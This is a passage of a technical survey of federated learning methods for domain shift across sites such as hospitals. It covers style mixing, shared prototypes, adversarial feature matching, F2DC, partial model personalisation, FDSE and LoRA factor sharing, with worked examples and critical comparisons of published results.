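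where $u$ is a new random number between 0 and 1 for every feature and every training step. The loss asks the network to classify both versions correctly and penalises the squared distance between their final features.

In the two-hospital example, a patient at A with a reading of 1 has a normalised value of 1 under A's own statistics. The value is 0.32 under the averaged statistics (a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1.58) and 0.58 under statistics halfway between the two. The network has to give the same answer for all three values.

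Starting from SiloBN, this raised average accuracy on unseen PACS domains from 80.8% to 84.1%. But normalising the second version with only the image's own statistics, which requires nothing from other sites, gave 82.5%. MixStyle, which swaps statistics between images in the same batch, gave 83.0% with the same losses. So most of the gain came from training the network to ignore style, and only about a point came from the other sites' information. Adding a small network that chooses how far to rely on each test image's own statistics raised accuracy to 85.5%. Relying on them entirely gave 13.0%, no better than guessing among seven classes.

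In *FedAlign*, Gupta, Sutar and colleagues (2025) have each site send the channel means and standard deviations of a tenth of its images, one set per image, which the server passes on to the other sites. Each site then restyles its features with statistics from this pool and adds losses that keep the features and predictions stable across the restyled versions. Accuracy on unseen domains rose from 76.9% to 83.0% on PACS and from 59.9% to 63.8% on a reduced version of DomainNet. They argue that means and standard deviations don't contain enough information to reconstruct an image. That is plausible for a single pair, but statistics for individual images reveal more about a patient than an average over a whole site.

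### Shared prototypes

Other methods align features instead of images. In FedProto, each site computes a prototype for each class, which is the average feature vector of that class, and sends its prototypes to the server. The server averages them by class to get global prototypes. Each site then adds a penalty to its training loss for the distance between its own features and the global prototype of the same class.

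Suppose the last layer has two features, and hospital B's scanner adds 1 to the second one:

| | Hospital A | Hospital B | Global prototype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (1, 0.5) |
| Malignant | (0, 1) | (0, 2) | (0, 1.5) |

Each prototype lies at a squared distance of 0.25 from its global counterpart. The penalty raises A's features by up to 0.5 and lowers B's by the same amount, until they meet.

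Many later methods use a contrastive loss, which also pushes features away from the wrong classes. If $h$ is an image's feature vector, $g^+$ the prototype of its class, and $s$ the cosine of the angle between two vectors, the loss is

$$-\log\frac{\exp(s(h,g^+)/\tau)}{\sum_k\exp(s(h,g^k)/\tau)}$$

A benign image at hospital B with features (1, 1) has a cosine of 0.95 with the benign prototype and 0.71 with the malignant one. The temperature $\tau$ controls how much this difference affects the loss. At 0.07 the loss is only 0.03, so the image has little effect on training. At 0.5 the loss is 0.48, and the image still has a noticeable effect.

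#### When the average represents no site

The global prototypes in the table match neither hospital's own prototypes, but they still work as shared targets because both hospitals arrange the two classes in the same way. If B's features for benign and malignant lesions were the reverse of A's, both global prototypes would be (0.5, 0.5), and the penalty would pull the two classes together. Sites that restart each round from the same global model are unlikely to differ that much, but photographs and sketches of the same object can still produce quite different features.

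FPL deals with this by clustering the sites' prototypes for each class, so that a class can have several targets. Le and colleagues instead keep one target per class and give more weight to unusual sites. If $p_m$ is site $m$'s prototype for a class and $\mu$ is the plain average, the target is

$$g=\sum_m\frac{d_m}{\sum_j d_j}\,p_m,\qquad d_m=\lVert p_m-\mu\rVert^2$$

The new target can be far from the average. If three sites have a prototype at 0 and a fourth has one at 4, the average is 1 and the new target is 3. When all but one of $n$ sites agree, the formula gives the remaining site a weight of $(n-1)/n$, which is 90% with ten sites. This helps if that site has an unusual scanner, but if it has only a few cases or many wrong labels, every other site trains towards its errors.

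Le and colleagues compared the three ways of combining prototypes, leaving the rest of their method unchanged:

| Combination rule | Digits | Office-Caltech10 | PACS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 86.4% | 69.7% | 79.9% |
| Clustering, as in FPL | 86.5% | 71.8% | 80.2% |
| More weight to distant sites | 87.3% | 72.8% | 82.3% |

The choice changes the score by 1 to 3 points. On PACS, FedAvg scored 77.4%, so most of the gain comes from the rest of the method, even with plain averages.

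Le and colleagues' method includes intra-domain prototypes, which never leave the site. The site mixes each feature vector with one from another class, $\tilde h_i=\gamma h_i+(1-\gamma)h_j$ with a random $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. It then averages the mixtures by class and pulls its features towards those averages. On PACS, this term alone gave 80.7%, compared with 79.4% for the shared prototypes alone. The term could behave differently on a hospital task with only two diagnoses, because $\gamma$ averages one half and both classes would have the same target on average. Le and colleagues tested it on seven and ten classes.

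*FedProIn* (Kumar, Garg and Sundaresan, 2026) applies prototypes to medical images. Each site trains its prototypes as parameters instead of averaging features. A class can have more than one prototype, which helps when a diagnosis has several typical appearances. The model assigns an image to the class of its nearest prototype. Two penalties limit drift during local training. One keeps the site's features close to those of the global model for the same image, and the other keeps the site's prototypes closer to the global ones than to its own from the previous round.

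The server averages each prototype across sites, weighting each site's version by how often the site used it. If one site's images were matched to a prototype 90 times and another's 10 times, their versions get weights of 90% and 10%, regardless of the sites' total sizes. This keeps a site with no cases of a rare subtype from diluting the prototype for it.

With ten sites, the method reached 81.1% accuracy on HAM10000, a collection of skin-lesion photographs, compared with 78.1% for FedAvg and 80.2% for FedProx. On blood-cell images it reached 95.8%, compared with 94.8% for FedAvg. Kumar and colleagues created the sites by splitting each collection into uneven class mixes, so these results concern label skew and don't show whether the method works across different scanners. In their tests, FedProto, in which sites share prototypes but not models, scored 59.8% on HAM10000, below the 61.0%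 for sites training alone. In tests by Le and colleagues, FedProto with model averaging added beat FedAvg on all three benchmarks. Prototypes seem to work better when added to model averaging than when they replace it.

### Staying close to the global model

MOON needs no prototypes. For each image, the site computes features with its current local model ($z$), the global model it received ($z_{\text{glob}}$), and its own local model from the previous round ($z_{\text{prev}}$). The extra loss is

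$$-\log\frac{\exp(s(z,z_{\text{glob}})/\tau)}{\exp(s(z,z_{\text{glob}})/\tau)+\exp(s(z,z_{\text{prev}})/\tau)}$$

It pulls a site's features towards the global model's and away from those the site produced on its own. This makes sense if the global model has the better features, but after averaging under feature shift, the global model is often worse on a site's own data than the local model was.

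Studies disagree on whether MOON outperforms FedAvg on PACS. Wang, Shen and colleagues found that MOON scored 62.6% and FedAvg 66.4%, and suggest that aligning with a compromised global model worsens results. Le and colleagues found 81.1% for MOON and 77.4% for FedAvg. They used a larger network (ResNet-18 instead of ResNet-10) and divided the ten sites differently among the four domains. The larger network may have produced a better global model, and so a better target for alignment, but neither study tested this.

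### Training against a site classifier

Adversarial methods train a second classifier to predict which site a feature vector came from. They train the feature extractor to raise this classifier's loss while keeping the loss on the main classification task low. With two sites, the site classifier's loss is 0.11 when it gives the correct site a probability of 90%, and 0.69 when it can't distinguish the sites and gives each 50%.

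The site classifier needs features from several sites, but each site has only its own. In *Feature Distribution Matching for Federated Domain Generalization*, Sun, Chong and Ochiai (2022) had every site send its features to the server in every round. The server also held unlabelled images from the domain where the model would be used. It trained the site classifier to distinguish a site's features from those of the server's images, then sent back gradients for the site to follow in the opposite direction. A second loss term reduced the maximum mean discrepancy between the two groups of features. The sites' models then voted on labels for the server's images, and the server trained on the result. The method improved accuracy by 8.8% on Digit-Five and 3.5% on Office-Caltech10, but it requires hospitals to send every patient's features to the server, which few would accept.

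Gupta, Sutar and colleagues avoid sending features for this step by training a classifier to separate a site's original features from its own restyled ones, in place of one that compares real sites.

According to *FedPall* (2025), methods that use only adversarial or only collaborative learning can miss information about the classes or leave differences between sites in place. FedPall therefore combines adversarial training with shared prototypes.

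### When matching features must cause errors

If a site classifier can only guess which site the features came from, the features follow the same distribution at every site. A shared distribution is harmful when the sites have different mixes of diagnoses.

At the two mammography sites, 12% of digital lesions and 41% of film lesions were malignant. If the features have the same distribution at both sites, any classifier that uses them must flag the same share of lesions as malignant at both. Its error rates at the two sites must then add up to at least 29 percentage points. For example, if it flags 12% of lesions, it misclassifies at least 29% of the film lesions. This limit does not apply to a model with unmatched features.

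*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) proved a general version of this argument. It uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence $D_{JS}$, a measure of the difference between two distributions that is 0 when they are identical. If $Y$ stands for the labels and $Z$ for the features, and the labels differ more between the sites than the features do, then

$$\varepsilon_A+\varepsilon_B\;\ge\;\tfrac12\Big(\sqrt{D_{JS}(Y)}-\sqrt{D_{JS}(Z)}\Big)^2$$

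With perfectly matched features, the theorem's lower bound on the joint error is half the divergence between the label distributions, or about 0.04 for the mammography sites. The direct count gives a much stronger bound, 0.29, but the theorem also covers features that match only partly. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) concludes that when label distributions differ, aligning features more closely raises the lower bound on the joint error for any algorithm.

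This is consistent with the upper bound. Matching the features reduces $D$ to zero, but it raises $\lambda^*$, because no classifier that uses the matched features can do well at both sites. A method that reduces only the first two terms of the bound cannot detect this increase.

The survey of domain adaptation describes the same effect in tests with three collections of digits (MNIST, USPS and SVHN). As training continued, accuracy on the new collection rose quickly and then fell, even though accuracy on the original collection kept improving. The fall was larger when the class proportions differed more between the two collections. A hospital could stop training at the peak, but would need labelled images to find it.

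### Matching within each class

The argument applies only when a method matches all the features together. If a method matches benign lesions with benign lesions and malignant with malignant, each site can have its own proportions of the two. Prototype methods match the average features of each class, and FedCiR matches each class's feature distribution.

FedCiR uses mutual information, which measures how much information one quantity gives about another. With $Z$ for the features, $Y$ for the label (here, the diagnosis) and $K$ for the site, it is designed to increase $I(Y;Z)$, so that the features help predict the diagnosis, and to reduce $I(Z;K\mid Y)$, so that among patients with the same diagnosis the features give no information about the site. Suppose a feature is always 0 for benign lesions at hospital A and always 1 for those at hospital B. If the hospitals have equally many benign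 lesions, the feature gives one bit of information about the site among those lesions, whereas a feature with the same distribution at both hospitals would give none.

Neither quantity can be computed at one site, so the server builds a substitute for the other sites' features:

1. It trains a small generator that turns a class name and random noise into a feature vector. The generator learns to produce vectors that the sites' classifiers, taken together, assign to the intended class.
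2. It summarises the generated vectors for each class by a mean $\mu_g$ and standard deviation $\sigma_g$ per feature, and sends these to the sites along with the generator.
3. Each site trains its classifier on some generated vectors as well as its own images, which raises $I(Y;Z)$.
4. Each site's extractor outputs a mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ for every feature of an image, and the loss adds the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the shared distribution for that class:

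$$\log\frac{\sigma_g}{\sigma}+\frac{\sigma^2+(\mu-\mu_g)^2}{2\sigma_g^2}-\frac12$$

If both standard deviations are 1 and the means differ by 1, this penalty is 0.5 for that feature. The sites send only their models, but the server needs each site's classifier separately, so the method would not work with secure aggregation. The generated vectors only have to satisfy the classifiers, so they may lie where no real scan's features would.

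FedSR limits features in a similar way without a generator, by penalising their length and the information they contain about the image beyond its label. On PACS, it beat FedAvg by 2.6 points in the comparison by Li, Lin and colleagues, 1.8 points in that by Yang and colleagues, and 0.8 points in that by Gupta, Sutar and colleagues.

Li, Lin and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 for 300 rounds with one domain per site:

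| Data | FedAvg | FedCiR | Pooled training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DomainNet | 60.0% | 65.2% | 78.1% |
| PACS | 52.6% | 58.8% | 81.3% |
| Office-Caltech10 | 62.7% | 66.1% | 81.5% |
| Camelyon17 | 79.9% | 80.5% | 94.9% |

FedCiR closed 18% to 29% of the gap to pooled training on the first three benchmarks. On Camelyon17, the only hospital data in the table, it gained just 0.6 points, less than the standard deviation between runs, and remained more than 14 points below pooled training. The other methods in that comparison also scored between 79.5% and 80.4% on Camelyon17.

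### Correcting site-specific features instead of removing them

Wang, Shen and colleagues object to removing everything that differs between sites. They argue that methods which delete or deactivate site-specific features lose useful clues, such as pen strokes, which are specific to sketches but also form a giraffe's outline. Their method, F2DC, presented at CVPR 2026, separates the features into two groups and repairs the group that depends on the site.

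The separation happens after the last convolutional block, where an image has 512 feature maps of 16 by 16 values. A small two-layer network, the decoupler, gives every value a score $S$, which becomes a mask:

$$M=\text{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac{S+\text{noise}}{\sigma}\right)$$

With $\sigma=0.1$ and no noise, a score of 0.5 gives a mask value of 0.99 and a score of $-0.5$ gives 0.01, so the mask is nearly binary, but gradients can still pass through it. During training, random noise can push the mask value for an uncertain score toward either 0 or 1. Multiplying the features $f$ by the mask gives the robust part $f^+=M\odot f$, and the rest is the site-related part $f^-=(1-M)\odot f$.

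The decoupler's loss penalises cosine similarity between $f^+$ and $f^-$. It also trains a small classifier to predict the correct label from $f^+$ and the highest-scoring wrong label from $f^-$, so values that mislead the classifier tend to end up in $f^-$.

A second small network, the corrector $C$, then repairs the site-related part:

$$f^\star=f^-+(1-M)\odot C(f^-)$$

Its loss trains the same small classifier to predict the correct label from $f^\star$. The rest of the network receives $f^++f^\star$, which equals $f+(1-M)\odot C(f^-)$ because $f^+$ and $f^-$ add up to the original features $f$. So F2DC keeps all the original features and adds a learned correction to those that the mask rejects.

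The server also changes the averaging weights using a measure called domain discrepancy. Despite its name, the measure depends only on a site's share of the images, not on how they look.

#### F2DC's results

Wang, Shen and colleagues trained a ResNet-10 for 100 rounds of ten epochs each. They used 20 sites for digits and ten for each of the other datasets, and each site had images from one domain.

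| Data | FedAvg | Best competing method | F2DC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (four collections) | 81.2% | 84.2% | 87.2% |
| Office-Caltech10 | 55.9% | 63.2% | 66.8% |
| PACS | 66.4% | 73.3% | 76.5% |

On PACS, F2DC halved the standard deviation of accuracy across domains from 11.7 to 5.8 points and raised accuracy in every domain, most of all for art paintings (from 52.5% to 68.7%). Fewer singular values of the features were close to zero than under FedAvg, so the features used more dimensions. F2DC uploads no more data than FedAvg, and a round took about 2% longer.

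The experiments that remove parts of the method support the motivation less clearly. On PACS, the model reached 75.1% with the robust features alone and 76.5% with the corrected ones added, so the correction that sets F2DC apart from methods that delete features added 1.3 points. The uncorrected site-related features alone scored 57.9%, even though training had pushed them towards wrong answers. They therefore contained a lot of information about the classes, but most of it was apparently in the robust features as well. Without the decoupling loss, the method still scored 73.6%.

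Personalisation may also explain part of the gain. Each site keeps its own decoupler, corrector and small classifier, which the server never averages. The decoupler and corrector contain batch normalisation layers, so each site also has some local normalisation, as in FedBN. None of these experiments gave sites extra local layers of the same size without the separation. When Wang, Shen and colleagues added the decoupler and corrector to FedAvg, FPL and two other methods, the four results rose from between 66.4% and 73.3% to between 74.8% and 75.5%. The final score evidently depends mostly on the added layers and hardly at all on the method they are added to.

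### Why the published gains are hard to compare

Nearly all these methods report results on PACS, but their figures for plain FedAvg differ by more than any method gains:

| Study | Network | Tested on | FedAvg | Proposed method | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li, Lin and colleagues | ResNet-18 | Training domains | 52.6% | 58.8% | 6.2 |
| Wang, Shen and colleagues | ResNet-10 | Training domains | 66.4% | 76.5% | 10.1 |
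| Le and colleagues | ResNet-18 | Training domains | 77.4% | 82.3% | 4.8 |
| Yang and colleagues | ResNet-18, pretrained | An unseen domain | 77.4% | 85.5% | 8.2 |
| Gupta, Sutar and colleagues | MobileNetV3-Large | An unseen domain | 76.9% | 83.0% | 6.0 |

FedAvg's best score is 25 points higher than its worst. It does better on unseen domains in the last two studies than on its own training domains in the first two, because the studies used different networks, starting weights, image sizes and numbers of sites. Its scores on DomainNet also differ between studies, with 40.0% in the study by Zhuang and Lyu and 60.0% in the one by Li, Lin and colleagues.

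The highest score in the second-to-last column therefore doesn't show which method is best. The gains within each study are more informative, but the researchers who proposed each method measured its gain themselves. The ranking of older methods also changes between studies. On PACS, FPL beat MOON by eight points in the experiments by Wang, Shen and colleagues but came half a point behind it in those by Le and colleagues.

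## Giving each site some layers of its own

In federated learning, each site can keep some parameters that the server never averages. FedBN does this with batch normalisation layers. The shared layers learn from every site's images, while the local layers can fit one site's scanner, patients or labelling habits. Researchers disagree about which layers should stay local.

### Partial sharing as an algorithm

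Pillutla, Malik and colleagues (2022), in *Federated Learning with Partial Model Personalization*, describe the general form. They divide the parameters into a shared part $u$ and a personal part $v_k$ for each site $k$, and minimise

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\alpha_k\,F_k(u,v_k)$$

where $F_k$ is the loss at site $k$ and $\alpha_k$ is the site's weight. In each round:

1. The server sends $u$ to the sites.
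2. Each site combines $u$ with the $v_k$ it kept from the previous round and trains on its own data.
3. The site sends back its new copy of $u$ and keeps $v_k$.
4. The server averages the copies of $u$.

In step 2, a site can train both parts together, which Pillutla and colleagues call FedSim. In their alternative, FedAlt, the site first trains $v_k$ with $u$ frozen, then $u$ with $v_k$ frozen. This lets the personal layers adjust to the newly averaged shared layers before the shared layers start to change, much as in the first stage of FedPFT. In tests on text and images, FedAlt scored higher than FedSim in eight of nine comparisons, but never by more than 0.4 points, so the order of training matters little.

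Early methods chose in advance which layers each site would keep. FedPer (2019) keeps the last layers local and trains them together with the shared layers. FedRep (2021) also keeps the last layers local, but alternates between training them and training the shared layers. LG-FedAvg (2019) keeps the early layers local and shares the late ones. In PartialFed (2021), each site loads only some of the global model's parameters before local training, and the choice adapts to the site.

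### The case for sharing early layers

FedPer and FedRep rely on the idea that early layers detect edges and textures that are useful at every site. The layer measurements in PLayer-FL support this for several mixtures of shifts, and Elhussein and colleagues use them to justify a rule for choosing which layers to share.

The rule comes from pruning, the practice of deleting weights that a network can do without. If a weight has value $\theta$ and gradient $g$, setting it to zero changes the loss by about $-\theta g$, so $(\theta g)^2$ estimates how much the weight matters. Let $s_k$ be the average of this quantity over the parameters of layer $k$. The federation sensitivity of layer $l$ is the running total up to that layer:

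$$\mathcal{F}_l=s_1+s_2+\dots+s_l$$

After one epoch, each site calculates the scores from weights and gradients it already has. The server adds the sites' scores and finds the first layer $p$ for which $\mathcal{F}_{p+1}/\mathcal{F}_p$ exceeds a threshold. The sites share layers 1 to $p$ and keep the rest local.

Suppose the averages for four layers are 0.010, 0.002, 0.003 and 0.045. The running totals are 0.010, 0.012, 0.015 and 0.060, and the ratios of each total to the one before it are 1.2, 1.25 and 4. With a threshold of 2, only the last ratio is large enough to mark a split, so the sites share the first three layers and each site keeps its own fourth layer.

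If the same four averages came in the opposite order, with the sensitive layer first, no ratio would exceed 1.2 and the sites would share every layer. The rule always shares the first layer, so it can never keep early layers local, which is a serious limitation when the sites use different scanners. Also, the score measures how much a layer matters to each site's own loss, not whether the sites need different weights there.

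Elhussein and colleagues compared PLayer-FL with 11 alternatives, including local-only training and a version that splits the network at a random layer. The scores are average F1 scores:

| Data | Local-only | FedAvg | Random split | PLayer-FL | Sites where PLayer-FL beat both local-only and FedAvg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | 75.9 | 75.6 | 76.5 | 79.3 | 100% |
| EMNIST | 56.9 | 64.2 | 57.1 | 62.2 | 0% |
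| CIFAR-10 | 61.6 | 65.4 | 65.7 | 67.1 | 100% |
| ISIC-2019 | 53.1 | 43.3 | 52.1 | 52.1 | 0% |
| Heart disease | 42.0 | 40.4 | 41.3 | 41.9 | 25% |
| Sent-140 | 57.4 | 52.6 | 55.7 | 59.6 | 20% |
| MIMIC-III | 58.6 | 63.0 | 61.0 | 63.0 | 50% |

PLayer-FL had the best average rank, 2.6, ahead of FedBABU at 4.1, which shares the early layers and leaves the last ones untrained until the end. PLayer-FL also ranked best for evenness across sites and for the share of sites where it beat both local-only training and FedAvg.

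The ranks make the method look safer than it is. It came seventh of 12 on EMNIST, although Elhussein and colleagues write that it came in the top three on every benchmark. They also describe it as protecting sites from doing worse than they would alone, but its average score was slightly below local-only training on ISIC-2019 and heart disease, the two datasets where each site is a hospital. On the skin lesions in ISIC-2019, it avoided most of the ten points that FedAvg lost. The random split did equally well there, so the sensitivity score probably contributed little to that result.

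### The case for keeping early layers local

Scanner differences enter the network through the pixels, and the fine-tuning experiments on brain scans suggest correcting them in the early layers. A local last layer can't always make up for a shared first layer that doesn't suit the scanner. In the two-hospital example, a shared first-layer unit that computes $\max(0,\,x-1)$ outputs zero for 84% of hospital A's patients and 50% of hospital B's. No last layer can tell apart the patients whose output is zero. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, keeping more of the early layers local also reduced the damage from averaging.

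Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Federated Learning with Domain Shift Eraser*, avoid choosing between early and late layers. Their method, FDSE, gives every convolutional layer a large part that all sites share and a small part that differs between sites:

1. The shared part, called the extractor, is an ordinary convolution with fewer outputs. If the original layer produced 64 feature maps, the extractor might produce 32.
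2. The site's own part, called the skew eraser, applies a few small filters to each of these maps separately and restores the original number. For a layer with 64 channels and filters five pixels wide, the eraser has 94 times fewer parameters than the extractor.
3. During local training, an extra loss term pulls the mean and variance of each eraser's output towards the global model's values for that layer.

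The extra term is

$$\frac1d\lVert\hat\mu-\mu_g\rVert^2+\left(\frac{\lVert\hat\sigma^2\rVert_1-\lVert\sigma_g^2\rVert_1}{d}\right)^2$$

where $d$ is the number of features, $\hat\mu$ and $\hat\sigma^2$ are the site's running statistics, and $\mu_g$ and $\sigma_g^2$ are the global ones. The second part compares only total variance. A site whose two features have variances of 1 and 3 pays no penalty against global values of 3 and 1, so the term aligns the spread of features only loosely.

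#### How FDSE averages the two parts

For each shared layer, the server scales every site's update to length 1 and finds the weights, adding up to 1, that make the combined update as short as possible. It then multiplies the combined update by the average length of the original updates. If two sites' updates point in the same direction and a third site's is at right angles to them, the third gets a weight of one half instead of one third. The combined update never points against any site's own update.

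The server also combines the erasers, but with different weights for each site. To get the weights, it divides the cosine similarities between the sites' eraser parameters by a temperature $\tau$ and applies a softmax. Suppose a site's eraser has similarities of 1 with itself, 0.9 with a second site's and 0.2 with a third's. With $\tau=0.1$, its next eraser is 73% its own and 27% the second site's, with almost nothing from the third. Hospitals with similar scanners could therefore help each other. The server needs every site's parameters separately for both calculations, so FDSE is incompatible with ordinary secure aggregation.

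#### FDSE's results

Wang and colleagues trained AlexNet, an older convolutional network, for 500 rounds with one visual domain per site. The scores are averages over the sites:

| Method | What differs between sites | DomainNet | Office-Caltech10 | PACS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local-only | Everything | 53.0% | 62.7% | 57.2% |
| FedAvg | Nothing | 67.5% | 86.3% | 72.1% |
| LG-FedAvg | Early layers | 68.0% | 87.3% | 76.7% |
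| FedBN | Batch normalisation layers | 72.3% | 87.0% | 79.5% |
| PartialFed | Layers chosen for each site | 73.5% | 88.3% | 79.2% |
| Ditto | A complete second model | 72.8% | 88.7% | 80.0% |
| FDSE | A small part of every layer | 74.5% | 91.6% | 82.2% |

FDSE scored highest on all three datasets and sent half as much data per round as FedBN. But the divided layers alone, without the extra loss term or either averaging rule, scored about the same as FedBN. Of these three additions, the rule for averaging the shared part mattered most. Removing it lowered the score by 1.2 to 3.0 points, compared with 0.2 to 2.3 for the similarity weights and 0.3 to 1.2 for the loss term. FDSE's advantage therefore comes more from handling conflicts between sites in the parameters they share than from erasing each site's skew.

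The LG-FedAvg results also give only limited support for keeping early layers local. LG-FedAvg beat FedAvg by 4.6 points on PACS but by 1.0 or less on the other two datasets. The comparison includes no method that keeps only the last layers local, so it can't show whether keeping the early layers or the last layers local works better.

### Large pretrained models and low-rank updates

Hospitals increasingly start from a large pretrained model instead of random weights. Sending all its parameters every round is expensive, so they often freeze it and train a small correction, most commonly with low-rank adaptation (LoRA). For a frozen weight matrix $W_0$, LoRA learns

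$$W=W_0+BA$$

where $A$ has $r$ rows and $B$ has $r$ columns. $A$ reduces the layer's input to $r$ numbers and $B$ turns these into a change in the output. A matrix with 768 rows and 768 columns has 589,824 entries, but with $r=8$ the two factors have only 12,288 between them.

The server can't simply average the factors. Averaging $B$ and $A$ separately gives

$$\bar B\bar A=\frac1K\sum_k B_kA_k-\frac1K\sum_k(B_k-\bar B)(A_k-\bar A)$$

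where the first term on the right is the average of the sites' actual updates. The second is an error that grows as the sites' factors move apart, like the error in the two-layer example earlier. Suppose one site has learned to pass the first input to the first output and another to pass the second input to the second output:

$$B_1A_1=\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad B_2A_2=\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

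The average of the two products has 0.5 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere. The product of the averaged factors has 0.25 everywhere, so each input affects the wrong output as much as the right one.

#### Which factor to keep local

Sites can reduce the problem by sharing only one of the factors, $A$ or $B$. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Shift-Dependent Asymmetry* that sites should keep $A$ local and share $B$ if their inputs differ, and do the reverse if their labelling differs.

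Suppose $r=1$ and a layer has two inputs. Hospital 1's scanner records the useful signal in the first input, and hospital 2's records it in the second. Hospital 1 needs $A=(1\;\;0)$ and hospital 2 needs $A=(0\;\;1)$, but both can use the same $B$. If they shared $A=(1\;\;0)$, the signal at hospital 2 would be lost before it reached $B$. If the scanners match but the doctors at hospital 2 outline a structure differently, the same signal should change the second output instead of the first. The hospitals can then share $A$ but need different versions of $B$.

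The proof covers a single linear layer and assumes that the differences between sites amount to rotations of its inputs or outputs. It also concerns how well $BA$ can approximate the whole ideal weight matrix. In practice, the frozen $W_0$ already provides most of that matrix, and $BA$ has to supply only the difference, which may not have the same structure. The result is a good reason to try the allocation, but it doesn't guarantee an advantage in a real network.

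In a segmentation network, an encoder turns the image into features and a decoder turns the features into an outline. Zhao and colleagues assume that scanner differences dominate in the encoder and annotation differences dominate in the decoder. Their method, FedIAT, therefore keeps $A$ local in every encoder layer and $B$ local in every decoder layer. Site-specific information can still leak into the shared factor, because its gradient depends on the local factor it multiplies. A second loss term discourages the shared factor from changing in the same direction as the local one.

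They tested FedIAT on the Segment Anything Model, a large network pretrained to outline objects in photographs. The retinal task had four public collections as sites, and the network had to outline the optic disc and cup. The measure is the Dice score, which describes the overlap between the predicted and true regions. These are the results with $r=8$:

| Method | Average Dice, four sites | Dice at Drishti-GS1 |
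|---|---|---|
| FedIT: average both factors | 77.3 | 57.7 |
| FedSA: same split in encoder and decoder | 83.0 | 80.6 |
| Opposite splits in encoder and decoder | 83.5 | 81.6 |
| FedIAT: opposite splits and second loss term | 84.5 | 85.4 |

On microscope images of cell nuclei from seven sites, FedIT averaged 79.1, FedSA 80.1 and FedIAT 81.4. With $r=16$, FedIAT beat FedSA by about one point on both tasks.

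Nearly all of FedIAT's improvement over FedIT on retinal images came from one site, Drishti-GS1, whose photographs show a narrower field of view than standard. That site's score rose by 28 points, while the other three sites gained less than one point each. At two of the nuclei sites, FedIAT scored lower than FedIT.

The opposite allocation beat FedSA's uniform split by only 0.4 points. Reversing it, with $B$ local in the encoder and $A$ local in the decoder, gave 82.5 or less. The order of the results matches the theory, but Zhao and colleagues report no variation between runs, so the 0.4-point gap could be due to chance. Keeping one factor local at all accounted for 5.7 of the 7.2 points between FedIT and FedIAT.

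### How far the type of shift explains the disagreement

Pillutla and colleagues directly compared keeping early layers local with keeping late layers local, though on phone-style data. In next-word prediction, accuracy was 25.1% with a local last block, 24.4% with a local first block and 23.8% with FedAvg. In speech recognition, the local first block did better, with 15.1% of words wrong compared with 15.5% for the local last block. Their explanation is that people choose different words after the same context, which is a form of concept shift, while speakers reading the same kind of text differ in accent and voice, which is feature shift.

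Other work follows the same pattern. *FedAPM* (2025) lists personalised judgements of photographs' beauty as a use for local last layers, a task where the right answer for the same image differs from person to person. In PLayer-FL, three of the seven datasets had only label skew, which affects the classifier most directly. In FDSE's benchmarks, sites differed only in visual style, which FDSE corrects at every layer.

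But the type of shift explains only part of the disagreement. In tests by Pillutla and colleagues, handwritten characters differ between writers mainly in appearance, yet keeping either the first or the last layers local scored about 93.6%. The two choices also differed by less than a point on words and speech. In FDSE's results table, Ditto, which gives each site a complete second model, does about as well as PartialFed, which chooses layers selectively. Having some local parameters seems to matter more than which layers they are in.

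Which layers to keep local also depends on the type of network. *FedPerfix* (2023) tested each type of layer in vision transformers and found that the self-attention layers and the classification head were sensitive to a site's data. It adds small learned inputs, called prefixes, to the attention layers at each site. Splitting such a network into early and late layers does not isolate the sensitive layers well, because every block contains an attention layer.

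Sites can instead measure which layers to keep local, as in the driving study by Verhoog and colleagues, which uses CKA to choose them in every round. On a detection score between 0 and 1, their method averaged 0.63, compared with 0.37 for FedAvg, 0.41 for FedBN, 0.43 for FedRep and 0.57 for sites training alone. Sites kept only about 5% of the parameters local, and a stricter threshold that kept 0.7% still gave 0.60. All five sites did better than they did alone. The sites differed in weather and light as well as class mix, and the last layers stayed mostly shared, which fits the argument that feature shift calls for changes before the classifier. However, FedAvg scored far below pooled training, which reached 0.66, so some of the gain may come from correcting for a network that averages unusually badly.

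If hospitals have different scanners but similar patients and labelling, small local corrections throughout the feature extractor, with a shared classifier, are therefore probably the better choice. If doctors label differently or the case mix differs a lot, a local classifier is the safer first step. Many federations have both problems, and no study described here compares the options on hospital data where only the scanner differs.

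### Small sites overfit their own layers

A personal layer is trained on only one site's images, and there may be few of them. The smallest FedISIC centre has fewer than 450 images, while a classifier that turns 512 features into eight diagnoses has 4,104 parameters. Pillutla and colleagues found that personalisation raised training accuracy for every participant but lowered test accuracy for some, mostly those with little data. Other participants with little data were among those that gained most, so a site's size doesn't predict whether it will benefit. Weight decay, dropout and a penalty for moving away from the shared model didn't solve the problem. Strengthening that penalty made accuracy more even across participants but lowered the average.

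Personal layers can also lose the ability to recognize classes missing from the site's own data, which is a problem when, for example, a hospital sees a rare diagnosis for the first time. In a landmark recognition task, participants had on average 88 photographs covering 25 of 2,028 landmarks, and about 23% of the test images showed landmarks missing from the participant's training data. Fine-tuning the whole model at each site gave 62.9% accuracy, compared with 51.4% for FedAvg. Adding personal modules called adapters to a shared model gave 66.4%, though the adapters made up only about an eighth of the parameters.

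Reducing the number of personal parameters is therefore a common remedy. *Federated Ensemble Learning with Progressive Model Personalization* (2026) trains several models in sequence. The first shares every layer, the second keeps its last layer local, the third keeps its last two local, and so on. Each model reweights the training examples based on the previous model's results, and the final prediction combines all the models. To limit overfitting, the method makes the personal layers narrower or restricts them to low-rank matrices. A rank of 4 reduces a 512-by-512 layer from 262,144 weights to 4,096.

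### An unseen site has no layers of its own

A hospital that joins after training receives the shared layers but no personal ones. It could start with the average of the other sites' personal layers, or borrow those of a similar site. In the driving study, the model trained on clear nights in Singapore scored 0.53 on scenes from rainy nights there, slightly better than the rainy-night site's own model, which scored 0.50. The model trained on clear days in Boston scored 0.47. The rainy-night validation set had only three scenes, so the ranking is uncertain, but layers from a well-chosen site may be a better start than layers trained on a small site's own data.

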